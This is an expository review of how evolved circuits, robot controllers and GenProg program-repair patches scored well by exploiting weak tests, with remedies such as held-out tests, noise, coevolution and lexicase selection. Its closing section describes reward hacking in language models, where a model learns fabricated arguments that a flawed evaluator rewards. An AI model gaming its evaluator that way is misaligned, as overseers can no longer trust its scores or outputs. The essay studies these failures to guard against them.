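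Some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only with the oscilloscope attached, because they used it as a path to ground. Checking such a circuit with the oscilloscope would not have revealed this dependence.

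Bird and Layzell present the radio as an achievement because evolution had built a sensor that nobody had specified. But it was a failure for anyone who needed an oscillator, despite its high score.

### Cheap exploits and suspicious scores

| Case | What the exploit needed | Did the score look odd? | Reported repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's walkers | A tall body | Not reported | One, successful |
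| Krcah's jumpers | A tower, later a top-heavy pole | Yes, after the first repair | One, which opened a new loophole |
| Punch's carbon | Atoms at one point | Not reported | One, which exposed a new flaw |
| GenProg, sorting | An empty output | No | Successful, rounds not given |
| GenProg, answer files | One deletion | Yes, many perfect scores at once | Successful, rounds not given |
| GenProg, time limit | A sleeping program | Not reported | Successful, rounds not given |
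| Ellefsen's networks | Memory of the last response | No | One, successful |
| Sims's swimmers | Fast twitching | Yes, impossible speeds | Successful, rounds not given |
| Cheney's robots | A body of few cells | Not reported | Three changes, successful |
| Feldt's brakes | A very large force | Yes, near-perfect at once | Not reported |
| Thompson's circuit | The chip's own physics | No | None in the 1996 paper |
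| Layzell's radio | An aerial and an amplifier | No | Not reported |

Most of the exploits in software were far simpler than the task. A tower needs no muscles and an empty list needs no sorting, so random mutation is likely to produce these before it produces the intended solution. The hardware cases fit this pattern less well. Layzell's radio was easier to evolve than an oscillator only because the board already supplied most of the parts. Thompson's circuit took thousands of generations to evolve and did the job he set. Its dependence on temperature was a by-product of how it kept time, and is not known to have made the task easier.

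A score that rose too far or too fast was a sign of a problem, as with Feldt's brakes and Krcah's second set of jumpers, but someone still had to watch the creature or read the code to find out what was wrong. Nobody would have investigated an exploit that raised the score by a believable 10%. The record therefore leaves out the exploits that nobody noticed, which are probably less obvious than a robot vibrating across the floor.

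*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the earlier collection, presents 26 cases from across machine learning. It argues that large pretrained models still show these failures and can make them worse. The cases support the first point well enough, but they were hand-picked, like the earlier ones, so the same limit applies.

### Repairs that lasted

The most durable repairs removed the condition the exploit depended on. Letting a creature settle before the test removes the energy it could gain by falling, whatever its shape. Putting the items in random order defeats every strategy based on their order, including those that had not yet evolved. Krcah's repair and the physicists' patch each ruled out only the trick already seen and left similar ones available.

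A narrow repair to the scoring can still be enough if the intended solution is the easiest one left. This probably happened with GenProg's web server. Many bad programs could still have passed six tests, but deleting POST no longer did, and a proper fix needed only a few edits. A narrow repair was not enough for Krcah, because a pole that topples in the right way was still much easier to evolve than a jump.

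Some of these exploits were predictable. Weimer recommends asking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. For example, a program that prints nothing will pass a test that only checks that some forbidden text is missing from the output. Thompson similarly made sure that a plain connection scored zero, and scoring a motionless tower by hand would have exposed the flaw in Krcah's first formula.

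Nobody would think to list an unplugged soldering iron among the things a circuit might depend on. Finding such a dependence requires changing the conditions, and they have to change during evolution for selection to work against it. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at once, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that relied on one chip would score lower on the others. He was not certain this would work, because ten chips cannot cover every combination of conditions, and he later tested it.

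## Experiments that checked evolved solutions outside the test

To measure how often selection goes wrong, researchers need to rescore every solution that passed, including the ones nobody suspects, on a held-out test. Stories about exploits cannot show this frequency. A held-out test is one whose results nobody has used to select or revise the candidates it measures. Researchers have rescored repaired programs by running new tests on them, and robot controllers by moving them from the simulator to a physical robot. Some also deliberately changed the conditions of selection, which can show what widens or narrows the gap between the original and held-out scores.

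### How GenProg breeds a patch

GenProg, the repair system that once fixed a web server by removing one of its features, starts with a faulty program and a set of tests. Most of the tests usually pass and define the behaviour to keep, and at least one fails because of the bug. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes how GenProg searches through candidate patches, each of which is a set of edits to the program. GenProg targets code that runs during the failing tests, and can delete a piece of it or insert a copy of code from elsewhere in the same program. It reuses existing code because programmers who get something wrong in one place have often got it right in another.

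GenProg runs the usual loop on these patches, with a weighted count of passed tests as the fitness function, until one passes every test or time runs out. If the search succeeds, GenProg removes any edits the patch doesn't need to pass every test.

### Patches that passed and were wrong

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in widely used programs such as PHP and Python. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) analyzed the 414 patches behind that result. The researchers first checked whether each patch was plausible, meaning that the patched program gave the right output for every input in the tests GenProg had used. They then examined each plausible patch to see whether it was correct. They did the same for RSRepair, which tries random edits instead of breeding them,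 and for AE, which searches without randomness.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible and equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 of 105 | 2 of 24 | 3 of 105 |

Of GenProg's 409 wrong patches, 304 did not even produce the right output on the tests. The scripts that ran the tests often did not check that the output was right. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and they accepted 137 patches that gave wrong output. For PHP, the script that checked each patch was written in PHP and ran on the patched copy, so a patch could break the script. The scoring software also counted some crashes as passes, which probably explains Weimer's story of a repair that always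 crashed.

The other 105 wrong patches passed real tests. Typically, the failing test was the only one that used some feature, so deleting the feature made the test pass. The patches for one libtiff defect deleted a faulty check for oversized numbers, which reopened a security hole that lets a remote attacker run code. Patches for the compression program gzip broke ordinary decompression. Working scripts would have rejected about three-quarters of the wrong patches, but 105 of the 110 patches left would still have been wrong.

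Deciding whether a patch is correct takes some judgement, and two members of the team, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, had built competing repair systems. But readers can check the verdicts, because the team wrote a test to expose the fault in each plausible patch it judged wrong, and the developers' own fixes pass these tests. The benchmark may be a little harsh on repair tools, because 36 of the 105 defects were, by the team's reading of the project histories, deliberate changes to what the program does. A tool would have to infer each change from a test or two.

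Qi and colleagues then reran GenProg with working scripts and the new tests, using the same random seeds that had led to wrong patches. It produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. When the team added tests that those patches failed, GenProg produced no patches.

A little arithmetic explains how better tests can leave a tool with nothing. Suppose the search can reach *c* correct patches and *w* wrong ones that pass the tests, and is equally likely to stop at any of them. The chance that an accepted patch is correct is then

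*c* / (*c* + *w*).

Better tests lower *w* but cannot raise *c*. If *c* is zero, a perfect set of tests rejects every patch. Qi and colleagues think this may have happened, because a later system called SPR can reach correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those patches are in GenProg's search space. They also suggest that GenProg searches badly. Most of the defects had only one failing test, so a program with 20 tests would start by passing 19, and a finished repair would pass all 20. Selection then has no partial progress to build on, and the search becomes little better than random.

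To see how much the evolutionary search contributed, the team built Kali, a tool that has no population or generations and can only remove functionality. Kali works through a list of suspicious statements, forcing a condition to be always true or always false, making a function return early, or deleting the statement. It accepts any change that passes the tests. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

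These results are strong evidence that bad solutions can pass a weak test. We can learn little from them about the added effect of many generations of selection, because Kali and RSRepair got much the same result as GenProg by trying many candidates and keeping those that passed.

### Two sets of tests for the same program

Smith and colleagues had two independent sets of tests ready before any repair began, whereas Qi and colleagues wrote their extra tests after seeing the patches. Smith and colleagues used much smaller programs, though. They took 998 faulty programs that students had submitted in an introductory course at the University of California, Davis. The six assignments were simple, such as finding the median of three numbers, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. The instructor had written one set of tests for each assignment from its description. The team generated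 the other set with a program called KLEE, so that its tests together exercised every branch of the instructor's solution. Each set had 6 to 10 tests.

In the main experiment, GenProg tried to repair 778 of the programs using the instructor's tests, and the team held out the generated tests. It found a patch that passed all the instructor's tests for 466 programs, or 60%. The median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the average was 68.7%. RSRepair, which the study calls by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair, had the same median and an average of 72.1%.

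A figure of 75% does not by itself show that the patches did harm, since the faulty programs may have passed no more than that beforehand. Smith and colleagues therefore measured the change as well. RSRepair's patches did more damage the better the program had been to start with. GenProg's trend ran slightly the other way. Its patches tended to break more held-out tests than they fixed in programs that had passed fewer than 75% of the supplied tests, and above that level they improved things very little. (The paper also concludes that both tools help bad programs on average, which does not match GenProg's fitted trend.)

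The team varied the quality of the selecting test by giving the tools random samples of 25%, 50% or 75% of the instructor's tests, as well as the full set. The smallest samples contained only two or three tests. Each tool made 20 attempts for each combination of program and sample size, or 62,240 in all. Patches that had to pass more of the instructor's tests also passed more of the held-out tests. This is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001), and because the samples were random, it is good evidence that using fewer tests causes part of the gap. But the effect was modest, and Smith and colleagues warn that none of their fitted trends explained much of the variation between patches.

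Swapping the two sets of tests made a larger difference. The patches did much worse when the tools used the generated tests for repair and the team held out the instructor's tests. One student's program for finding the median of three numbers shows how this can happen. It passed five of the six generated tests and six of the instructor's seven. GenProg's patch made it return the third number in nearly every case where the second was smaller than the first. Only one generated test, 2, 0, 1, has a second number smaller than the first, and its third number happens to be the median, so the patched program passed all six. Given 6, 2, 8, the patched program returns 8 instead of 6, and it failed two of the instructor's tests that the student's faulty version had passed.

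However, the swap is weaker evidence than the random samples because it changed both the test used for selection and the held-out test. Some of the difference could arise because the instructor's tests are harder to pass.

Smith and colleagues also tried two remedies. They first removed unneeded edits from the patches, because a short patch seems less likely to contain special handling for particular tests, but this made no measurable difference. They then combined several patches for the same program and took the most common output. This barely helped, so the patches must often have made the same mistakes, and combining candidates cannot remove an error that the test rewards in all of them.

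The students' own final programs also failed held-out tests, and the tools' patches were not significantly worse. Students could submit an assignment as often as they liked, and each time they learned only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed. This resembles iterated model selection, where a person revises something in response to a score. But beginners write faulty programs anyway, and the study had no group of students who worked without the score, so it does not show that repeated scoring caused their failures.

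### What repair research did next

*Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) reports that before Smith and colleagues' study, researchers seldom judged a repair tool by whether its patches did what the developers wanted. Most counted plausible patches, meaning those that passed the tests. Once correctness became the goal, many groups tried to strengthen the tests by generating new inputs, and some later trained models to predict from a patch's code whether the patch is correct.

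Generating test inputs is easy, but each one also needs a correct expected output. The faulty program cannot always supply it, because its own output may be wrong. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports a trial of generated tests on 224 bugs in Java programs. The extra tests often led the repair tools to a different patch, but they were not effective at turning wrong patches into correct ones.

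The formula above suggests that tools should look through more candidates to raise *c*. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) examined this option for SPR and a related system, Prophet, and found that a larger and richer set of possible patches can contain correct ones for more defects but can also make them harder to pick out. The older tools' search spaces held very few correct patches and many more that were plausible but wrong.

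Repair tools that don't rely on trial and error have the same problem. Some work out what a piece of code would have to compute to pass the tests, and then construct code that does so. Le, Thung and colleagues, in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, tested such tools on the student programs and a second benchmark and found that their patches also fit the supplied tests but failed elsewhere. Both kinds of tool overfit because the tests are incomplete. Motwani, Soto and colleagues, in *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, studied the same problem in real Java programs, using four tools including GenProg.

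### How much noise a simulator needs

When a controller evolves only in simulation, the physical robot can serve as the held-out test. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) used this approach to test how random noise in the simulator affects the reality gap. The team built a simulator of the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors, from measurements of its sensors and motors. The robot had to avoid obstacles in one task and drive towards a lamp in the other. For each task, they evolved five controllers with no noise in the simulator, five with the noise level measured on the robot, and five with twice that level. They then ran the controllers on the real Khepera and scored each out of ten for how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The average scores were as follows.

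| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best results in both tasks, by 1.2 to 2.4 points. Each noise level had ten controllers, and the marks overlap between levels, ranging from 4 to 8 without noise, from 6 to 10 with realistic noise and from 2 to 8 with double noise. Jakobi and colleagues marked the controllers themselves and acknowledge that the marks are subjective. They do not mention hiding the noise level from the people marking.

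The individual failures are more convincing than the averages because the team could trace their causes. One controller from the noiseless simulator scored well by circling the arena indefinitely, turning exactly ninety degrees each time, even though it could not sense anything on one side. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it drifted off this path and ran into things.

Too much noise in the simulator caused a less obvious failure, in which a controller evolved to rely on the noise. This light-seeking controller used a sensor on each side to drive the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensor readings were close to the threshold for driving the wheels. In the simulator, the doubled noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold together, which drove the robot forward. The real sensors were too steady for that, so the robot jittered from side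 to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed away into the wall. The controller scored 7 out of 10 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 out of 10 for how closely its real behaviour matched the simulation.

### Varying what the controller should not use

Jakobi drew a general method from this failure. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997) divides the contents of a simulator into two parts. The base set contains the few interactions that the task needs and that the designer has modelled with some care, such as how the robot moves when its wheels turn. The implementation aspects are everything else, included only because the program needs some value there.

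The designer then varies both parts at random from one trial to the next. The base set varies a little, so a controller has to tolerate small errors in the model. The implementation aspects vary so much that a controller cannot reliably do well by using them. Jakobi stresses that they must differ between trials, because a controller can rely on noise that is always present during a trial.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut scores 1 when some accident of the simulator is present and 0 when it is absent, while a sound controller scores 0.8 either way. Selection favors the shortcut if the accident is present in every trial, but favors the sound controller if the accident is present in a random half of the trials, because the shortcut then averages only 0.5.

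The number of trials per evaluation also matters. With two trials, as in the 1995 experiments, the shortcut would still get a perfect score by luck in a quarter of evaluations. With ten, the number Jakobi used in 1997, it would score higher than the sound controller in only about 1% of them.

Jakobi tested the method with a task that needs a simple memory. A Khepera robot drives down a corridor, passes a light on its left or right, and has to turn towards that side when it reaches a T-junction. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and did not contain a T-junction. When the robot had gone far enough down one corridor, the program moved it into the middle of another, facing the wall. This left a stretch of wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so he made the sensor readings from that stretch high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. He also varied the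 width of the corridors between 13 and 23 cm, the robot's starting angle, the length of the lit section, and how the wheels and sensors responded.

Jakobi evolved controllers in simulation for about 1,000 generations, which took four hours on a computer and would have taken more than 17 months on a robot. He then moved one controller to a real Khepera robot and ran it 60 times in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide, with the light on each side equally often. It turned the correct way every time, even in the 11 cm corridor, which was slightly narrower than any in the simulator.

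This is an impressive result for such a crude simulator, but all 60 trials tested the same controller. They show that this controller was reliable, but not how often the method produces one like it. A controller that failed one time in 20 would have less than a 5% chance of completing 60 trials without an error. Jakobi reports a second success, in which a robot with a camera learned to steer towards a triangle and away from a square. However, he does not compare the maze controller with controllers that evolved in the same simulator without the variation between trials. The argument that variation made the difference therefore rests on his reasoning and on the contrast with the 1995 failures, which involved other tasks and a different simulator.

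The method also depends on the designer's ability to list what might go wrong. Jakobi says identifying the implementation aspects is the hardest part, since many are side effects of how someone wrote the program. If the designer adds too much variation to be safe, no controller can cope and nothing useful evolves.

### Predicting where the simulator is wrong

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, whose four-legged robot walked three times as far in simulation as it did on the floor, developed the transferability approach, which leaves the simulator unchanged and tries to learn which behaviours it simulates inaccurately. Each candidate gets two scores: the distance it covers in simulation, and a prediction of how much its behaviour will differ on the real robot. To make these predictions, the system tests a small number of candidates on the robot during evolution, measures the difference between their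 simulated and real behaviour, and uses a statistical model based on these measurements to estimate the difference for the rest.

The algorithm discards a candidate only if another candidate is at least as good on both scores and better on one. It does not add the two scores together. The following gaits are invented.

| Gait | Distance in simulation | Predicted difference on the robot |
|---|---|---|
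| A | 1,250 mm | 900 mm |
| B | 1,000 mm | 60 mm |
| C | 950 mm | 300 mm |

Gait B beats C on both measures, so C is eliminated. A and B both survive, because A goes farther in simulation and B should transfer better. Selection on distance alone would have kept A and might have lost B. At the end, the designer picks a fast gait from those with a low predicted difference, in this case B.

The approach suits the four-legged robot well because many of its fast gaits also worked on the floor. The search only had to avoid the fast gaits that didn't, and the team found that a few robot trials were enough for this. If every good solution were one that the simulator modeled inaccurately, the second score would steer the search away from all of them.

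Unlike Jakobi's method, this one does not require anyone to guess in advance what the simulator gets wrong, but it does require access to the real robot during evolution. Once the results of the robot trials guide the selection of candidates, those trials are no longer held-out tests of the candidates. An unbiased measure of the final gait therefore requires new trials, which should include other floors if the gait will be used on them.

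### More than one chip

Thompson found with his first circuit that testing on a single chip under one set of conditions can mislead selection much as a simulator can, even though the circuit evolves on real hardware. He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips under different conditions. This applies the same principle as Jakobi's method, because a circuit that relies on one chip's quirks would not reliably score well. He returned to the problem in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and, with Layzell, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

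A perfect score on all ten chips would not show that the dependence had disappeared, because evolution could fit a circuit to those ten. The circuit must also be tested on an eleventh chip that was not used in selection, and at temperatures outside the range used during evolution. The more the ten chips differ from one another, the less likely it is that a circuit that works on all of them will fail on the eleventh.

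### Measuring the damage and finding the cause

| Study | What the researchers varied | Check outside the selecting test | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Quality of the tests, in reruns only | New tests and the developers' own fixes | 414 GenProg patches for 55 defects |
| Smith and colleagues | Number and origin of the tests | A second, independent set of tests | 778 small programs, 62,240 attempts per tool |
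| Jakobi and colleagues | Noise in the simulator | Subjective marks on a real robot | 30 controllers |
| Jakobi, maze task | Nothing | 60 trials on a real robot | 1 controller |

Qi and colleagues mainly measured how large the gap was for one well-known system on real software, and their result is hard to dispute because the tests that exposed the gap are public. Only Smith and colleagues and the 1995 robot experiments systematically varied the test used for selection and compared the results. Both found that the test's quality affects the gap, although the effect was modest in the program study, which had a very large sample, and appeared larger in the robot study, which had a very small one.

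The size of the gap in these studies does not generalize to other kinds of selection. GenProg stops searching at the first patch that passes, and six tests leave a great deal unchecked. A developer with thousands of test questions can check more, but may keep selecting long after the first success. None of these experiments varied the number of generations or how strongly selection favoured high scorers, so they cannot show whether the gap keeps growing as selection repeatedly uses the same test.

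## Experiments in which the test changes with the population

One way to stop a population from adapting to a test is to keep changing the test. In coevolution, the tests or opponents are themselves a population under selection, so tests soon emerge that expose any weakness that spreads among the candidates. Experiments since 1990 have produced better solutions this way. They have also produced candidates that fit only their current opponents, and because both sides change, it is hard to tell whether either has improved.

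### Sorting networks and their parasites

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, looked for short sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers at two positions in a list if they are in the wrong order. For example, comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again sorts any three numbers. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list, so eight tests are enough to fully check a network for three numbers.

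Without its last comparison, the network still passes seven of the eight tests, failing only on 1, 1, 0, which it turns into 1, 0, 1. Hillis worked with lists of 16 numbers, for which a complete check takes 65,536 tests, and a faulty network may fail very few of them. At first he scored each network on a random sample of tests. After a few generations almost every network passed most of the sample, so the scores hardly separated good networks from slightly better ones. If a network fails on one list in a thousand, fifteen random tests would reveal the fault only about 1.5% of the time.

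Hillis therefore let the tests evolve too. He called the networks hosts and the tests parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 lists and shared a grid location with one network. The network scored by sorting the parasite's lists, and the parasite scored a point for each list the network failed to sort. When networks with a particular fault became common, parasites whose lists exposed that fault multiplied and lowered those networks' scores. Networks that could sort those lists then took over, and the lists stopped earning points for the parasites.

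The best network Hillis found without parasites used 65 comparisons, and with parasites he found one that used 61. The best network known at the time, discovered in 1969, used 60. Runs with fixed criteria tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites showed no such tendency after tens of thousands.

One strength of the result is that anyone can fully check a finished network without relying on the parasites. But Hillis gave evolution a head start by filling the initial population with the 32 comparisons that open most of the best known networks. He also reports only the best network of each kind, and gives neither averages nor the number of runs. He tried two other ways of varying the tests, over time and across the grid, but describes only the evolving parasites because they gave the most interesting results. So we can't tell from the paper how much of the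 gain came from selecting hard tests and how much from just changing them.

Sorting also suits this method unusually well. A computer can check whether any output is in order, so nobody has to supply the correct output for each new test. In program repair, by contrast, finding the correct output for a new input is often the hard part.

### When one side always wins

Hillis's scoring gave the most points to parasites that defeated their host networks completely. If every parasite does that, every network scores zero and selection has no differences to act on, a problem researchers call disengagement.

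In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) reproduced disengagement in a very small model. They evolved two populations, hosts and parasites, each with 25 strings of 100 bits that were all zeros at the start. Each string met five members of the other population, and the string with more ones won. To give the parasites an advantage, Cartlidge and Bullock made a mutating bit become a one three times out of four in parasites, but only half the time in hosts. In a typical run, the parasites got so far ahead that the populations were disengaged from about generation 250 to generation 500.

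Both populations got worse during that time. Without selection, mutation moves the hosts towards 50% ones and the parasites towards 75%. At the model's mutation rate of 3%, the distance to these levels halves about every 23 generations, so hosts with 90% ones would fall to 70% after 23 generations and 60% after 46. Even a good population therefore loses its gains when it faces a test that none of its members can pass.

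Their remedy was to make the parasites milder. Let *x* be a parasite's win rate divided by that of the best current parasite. Its fitness is then

2*x*/*λ* − *x*<sup>2</sup>/*λ*<sup>2</sup>,

where the designer chooses *λ*. If *λ* = 0.75, a parasite with the top win rate gets a fitness of 0.89, while one that wins three-quarters as often gets 1. Selection now favours parasites that sometimes lose, and the hosts that beat them gain an advantage over the hosts that don't. Cartlidge and Bullock repeated their run with the same random numbers but switched to milder parasites at generation 250, and the long disengagement did not occur. This is a clean comparison, although it is only one run, which they chose as typical. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), an earlier paper by the same pair, suggests that milder parasites can help with sorting networks too.

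A milder parasite is also an easier test, so if *λ* is too low, both populations stagnate below the level they could have reached. The best value of *λ* changes during a run, and Cartlidge and Bullock had no successful way to adjust it automatically.

### When old weaknesses return

Two populations can keep adapting to each other for thousands of generations without improving overall. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) used simple number games to study one reason for this, which they call intransitive superiority. As in rock-paper-scissors, A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A.

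An invented game of this kind shows the damage that can result. Each player is a pair of numbers, and the designer wants both to be high. When two players meet, they are compared only in the position where their numbers are closest, and the player with the higher number there wins.

| Player | Numbers | Beats | Deciding position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 6 | B | Second, 6 against 5 |
| B | 4, 5 | C | Second, 5 against 4 |
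| C | 2, 4 | A | First, 2 against 1 |

A population of Bs will give way to A, A will give way to C, and C to B again. Every newcomer beats the type it replaces, yet C, which arrives two wins after B, is lower than B on both numbers. Watson and Pollack distinguish a player's perceived performance, which here is a string of wins, from its performance on an external measure.

Win rates cannot reveal a cycle like this, because if both sides improve or get worse at the same speed, each still wins about half the time. In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a better measure, in which the experimenter saves the champion of every generation and, after the run, plays each one against the opposing champions of all earlier generations. If a population has improved steadily, its late champions beat all the old opponents, whereas in a cycle they beat the opponents of some periods and lose to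 those of others.

Champions that beat all their old opponents may still be weak against new ones. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish progress against current opponents, old opponents, and new opponents, and call the last kind global. A measurement of global progress is a held-out test. They reviewed earlier experiments and found no evidence of long-term global progress. Most often, populations repeatedly abandoned and rediscovered similar strategies.

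### Settling at a mediocre level

Coevolution can also stall too early. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) traces this observation to 1998 work by Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack. An arms race needs a balance in which neither side collapses, but some balances are stable equilibria, usually called mediocre stable states, in which both sides stop innovating.

Cartlidge and Bullock produced one while testing a standard way to stop cycling. In their second model, hosts and parasites were again strings of 100 bits. Each contest compared the two strings only at the positions where the parasite had ones, or only at the positions where it had zeros. The more ones the parasite had, the more likely the contest was to use the positions with ones. The host won if it matched the parasite in at least 30 of the positions used.

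Ordinary coevolution produced a cycle in which hosts with many ones spread, then parasites with many zeros, then hosts with many zeros, and so on. Resource sharing stopped the cycling. Under this scheme, all the strings that beat an opponent split a single point, so a string scores more for beating an opponent that few others can beat. But the hosts divided into two groups, one specialising in ones and the other in zeros. The parasites settled at about half of each, and the hosts won roughly half their contests. A host that could win both kinds of contest was possible but never evolved.

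Some arithmetic suggests why. Against a parasite with 50 ones and 50 zeros, a host made entirely of ones matches all 50 positions in one kind of contest and none in the other, so it wins half the time. A host with 50 ones in random places matches 25 positions on average but needs 30 to win, so it wins about 4% of the time. A successful generalist needs its ones in the right places, and most of the intermediate hosts in its evolution would do worse than the specialists.

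| | Without resource sharing | With resource sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Full-strength parasites | Cycling, with occasional disengagement | Two groups of specialists, indefinitely |
| Mild parasites (*λ* = 0.5) | Generalist hosts | Two groups at first, then generalists |

Mild parasites no longer gained by winning as often as possible, so hosts could survive with less specialised strings and escape the trap. Cartlidge and Bullock designed this game to contain such traps, so their results show that the failures can happen and why, but provide little evidence of how often they happen in practical problems.

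### Keeping old opponents

The standard remedy for cycling is to keep an archive of past opponents, sometimes called a hall of fame, which new candidates have to beat as well as the current opponents. In the game with pairs of numbers, C can replace A when A is the only opponent. But if the archive contains both A and B, C wins only one of its two contests. A player with the numbers 5 and 7 is higher than each of them in both positions, so it beats both, and selection now favours a player that is actually better.

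*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used such an archive in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more short programs, called warriors, run in a shared memory and can overwrite each other's instructions. The last one still running wins. A language model wrote and altered the warriors, which were kept or discarded based on their scores in simulated battles.

The team evolved warriors for a single round against a fixed opponent. For 283 of 294 warriors written by people, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. But each evolved warrior had adapted to its own training opponent, and any single one beat only about 28% of the human-written warriors.

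In the full method, each round evolves a new warrior against all the champions of earlier rounds. Later warriors did better against human-written warriors that had played no part in selection, so this was global progress in Simione and Nolfi's sense. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, which Kumar and colleagues compare to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The similarity might also mean that the warriors share weaknesses, which only an unfamiliar type of opponent would reveal.

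Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of archives. By round 20 the newest champion is only one of 20 opponents, and the fitness function changes less with each round. A large archive therefore starts to resemble the fixed test that coevolution was supposed to replace. Candidates evolved against an archive have sometimes lost to candidates evolved without one, so beating every archived opponent doesn't guarantee general strength.

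### Changing the cases at random

Much of this trouble comes from managing a second population. Genetic programming, which evolves programs or formulas, often uses methods that take less computation and need only a collection of test cases.

One is random down-sampling, which tests each generation on a different random subset of the cases. Suppose there are 70 cases, and a formula changes to fit a random error in one of them. This cuts its error on that case by 9 but adds 0.1 on each of the other 69. If every generation uses all 70 cases, the formula's total error is 2.1 lower than that of an otherwise identical rival, so it wins every time. If each generation uses seven random cases, it wins only when the one case is among them, which happens a tenth of the time. In the other generations it loses by 0.7. The result of a tournament depends only on which candidate did better, not by how much,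 so the occasional large win does not make up for nine small losses. Jakobi's varied simulators worked on the same principle.

Another method, lexicase selection, keeps the same cases but changes how the program chooses parents. It puts the cases in random order and keeps only the candidates that do best on the first one. It then keeps the best of those on the second case, and so on, until one candidate is left or the cases run out. It reshuffles the cases for the next parent.

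| Candidate | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Total | Chance of selection by lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 3 | 75% |
| Q | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 | 25% |
| R | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 2 | 0% |

A tournament based on totals would rank Q last. Lexicase selects Q whenever case 4 comes first, so the only known solution to that case stays in the population. When cases are scored by numerical error instead of pass or fail, a variant also keeps candidates within a small margin of the best.

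*Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (Geiger, Briesch and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. The team used three artificial problems and four real data sets. Each run evolved 500 formulas for 2,000 generations, and each setting had 30 runs. The team made 70% of the data available for selection and kept the other 30% to measure error on unseen cases. With down-sampling, each generation used only a tenth of the cases available for selection.

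In most settings, down-sampling narrowed the gap between the error on the selection data and the error on unseen data. The effect was clearest for tournament selection, which did significantly worse than lexicase on two of the artificial problems without down-sampling but equally well with it. Down-sampling also kept the formulas shorter. Without it, the median formula under tournament selection grew to as much as four times the size of the median under lexicase. The runs all lasted the same number of generations, so the down-sampled ones did better while evaluating far fewer cases.

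The benefit depended on the number of input variables. In an artificial problem with five variables, all of them relevant, both selection methods did better using every case. When the team added irrelevant variables, for a total of 25 or 50, down-sampling did better. Results on real data were similar. Down-sampling made no notable difference on the two sets with five or six variables, but it clearly reduced the gap for car prices, which had 15. This is probably because more irrelevant variables give a formula more accidental patterns to fit.

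This is good evidence for symbolic regression, but Geiger and colleagues note that in earlier studies of program synthesis, combining down-sampling with lexicase selection reduced overfitting little or not at all. GenProg's task of repairing code is closer to program synthesis than to symbolic regression, so the combination might do little to reduce overfitting in code repair.

Random subsets also come from a fixed stock of cases, so a fault that affects every case, such as a test script that never checks the output, affects every subset. In contrast, Hillis's parasites could produce any list of 16 numbers, including ones nobody had thought to try.

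### Evaluators that adapt together with models

In language model training, the test is often a second model that scores the first one's outputs. Training pushes the first model towards higher scores, and the evaluator may change too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a review by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines reward hacking as raising the reward while neglecting or damaging the objective behind it, and attributes it to three interacting forces. Developers compress many human aims into a simple score, training searches hard for high scores, and the evaluator and model adapt to each other.

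They warn that, in the last of these, the two often converge on "shared blind spots rather than eliminating them". Their example is a flawed evaluator that gives the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. If fabrication is easier, training will push the model towards it. If developers then retrained the evaluator on outputs that it, or a similar model, had already approved, the fabricated arguments would count as good examples. The evaluator would accept them more readily, and its scores would keep rising throughout.

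That outcome resembles a mediocre stable state, but it comes about differently. Cartlidge and Bullock's parasites were still being selected for beating the hosts when progress stopped, whereas an evaluator trained on the approvals of similar models has no comparable reward for finding a mistake.

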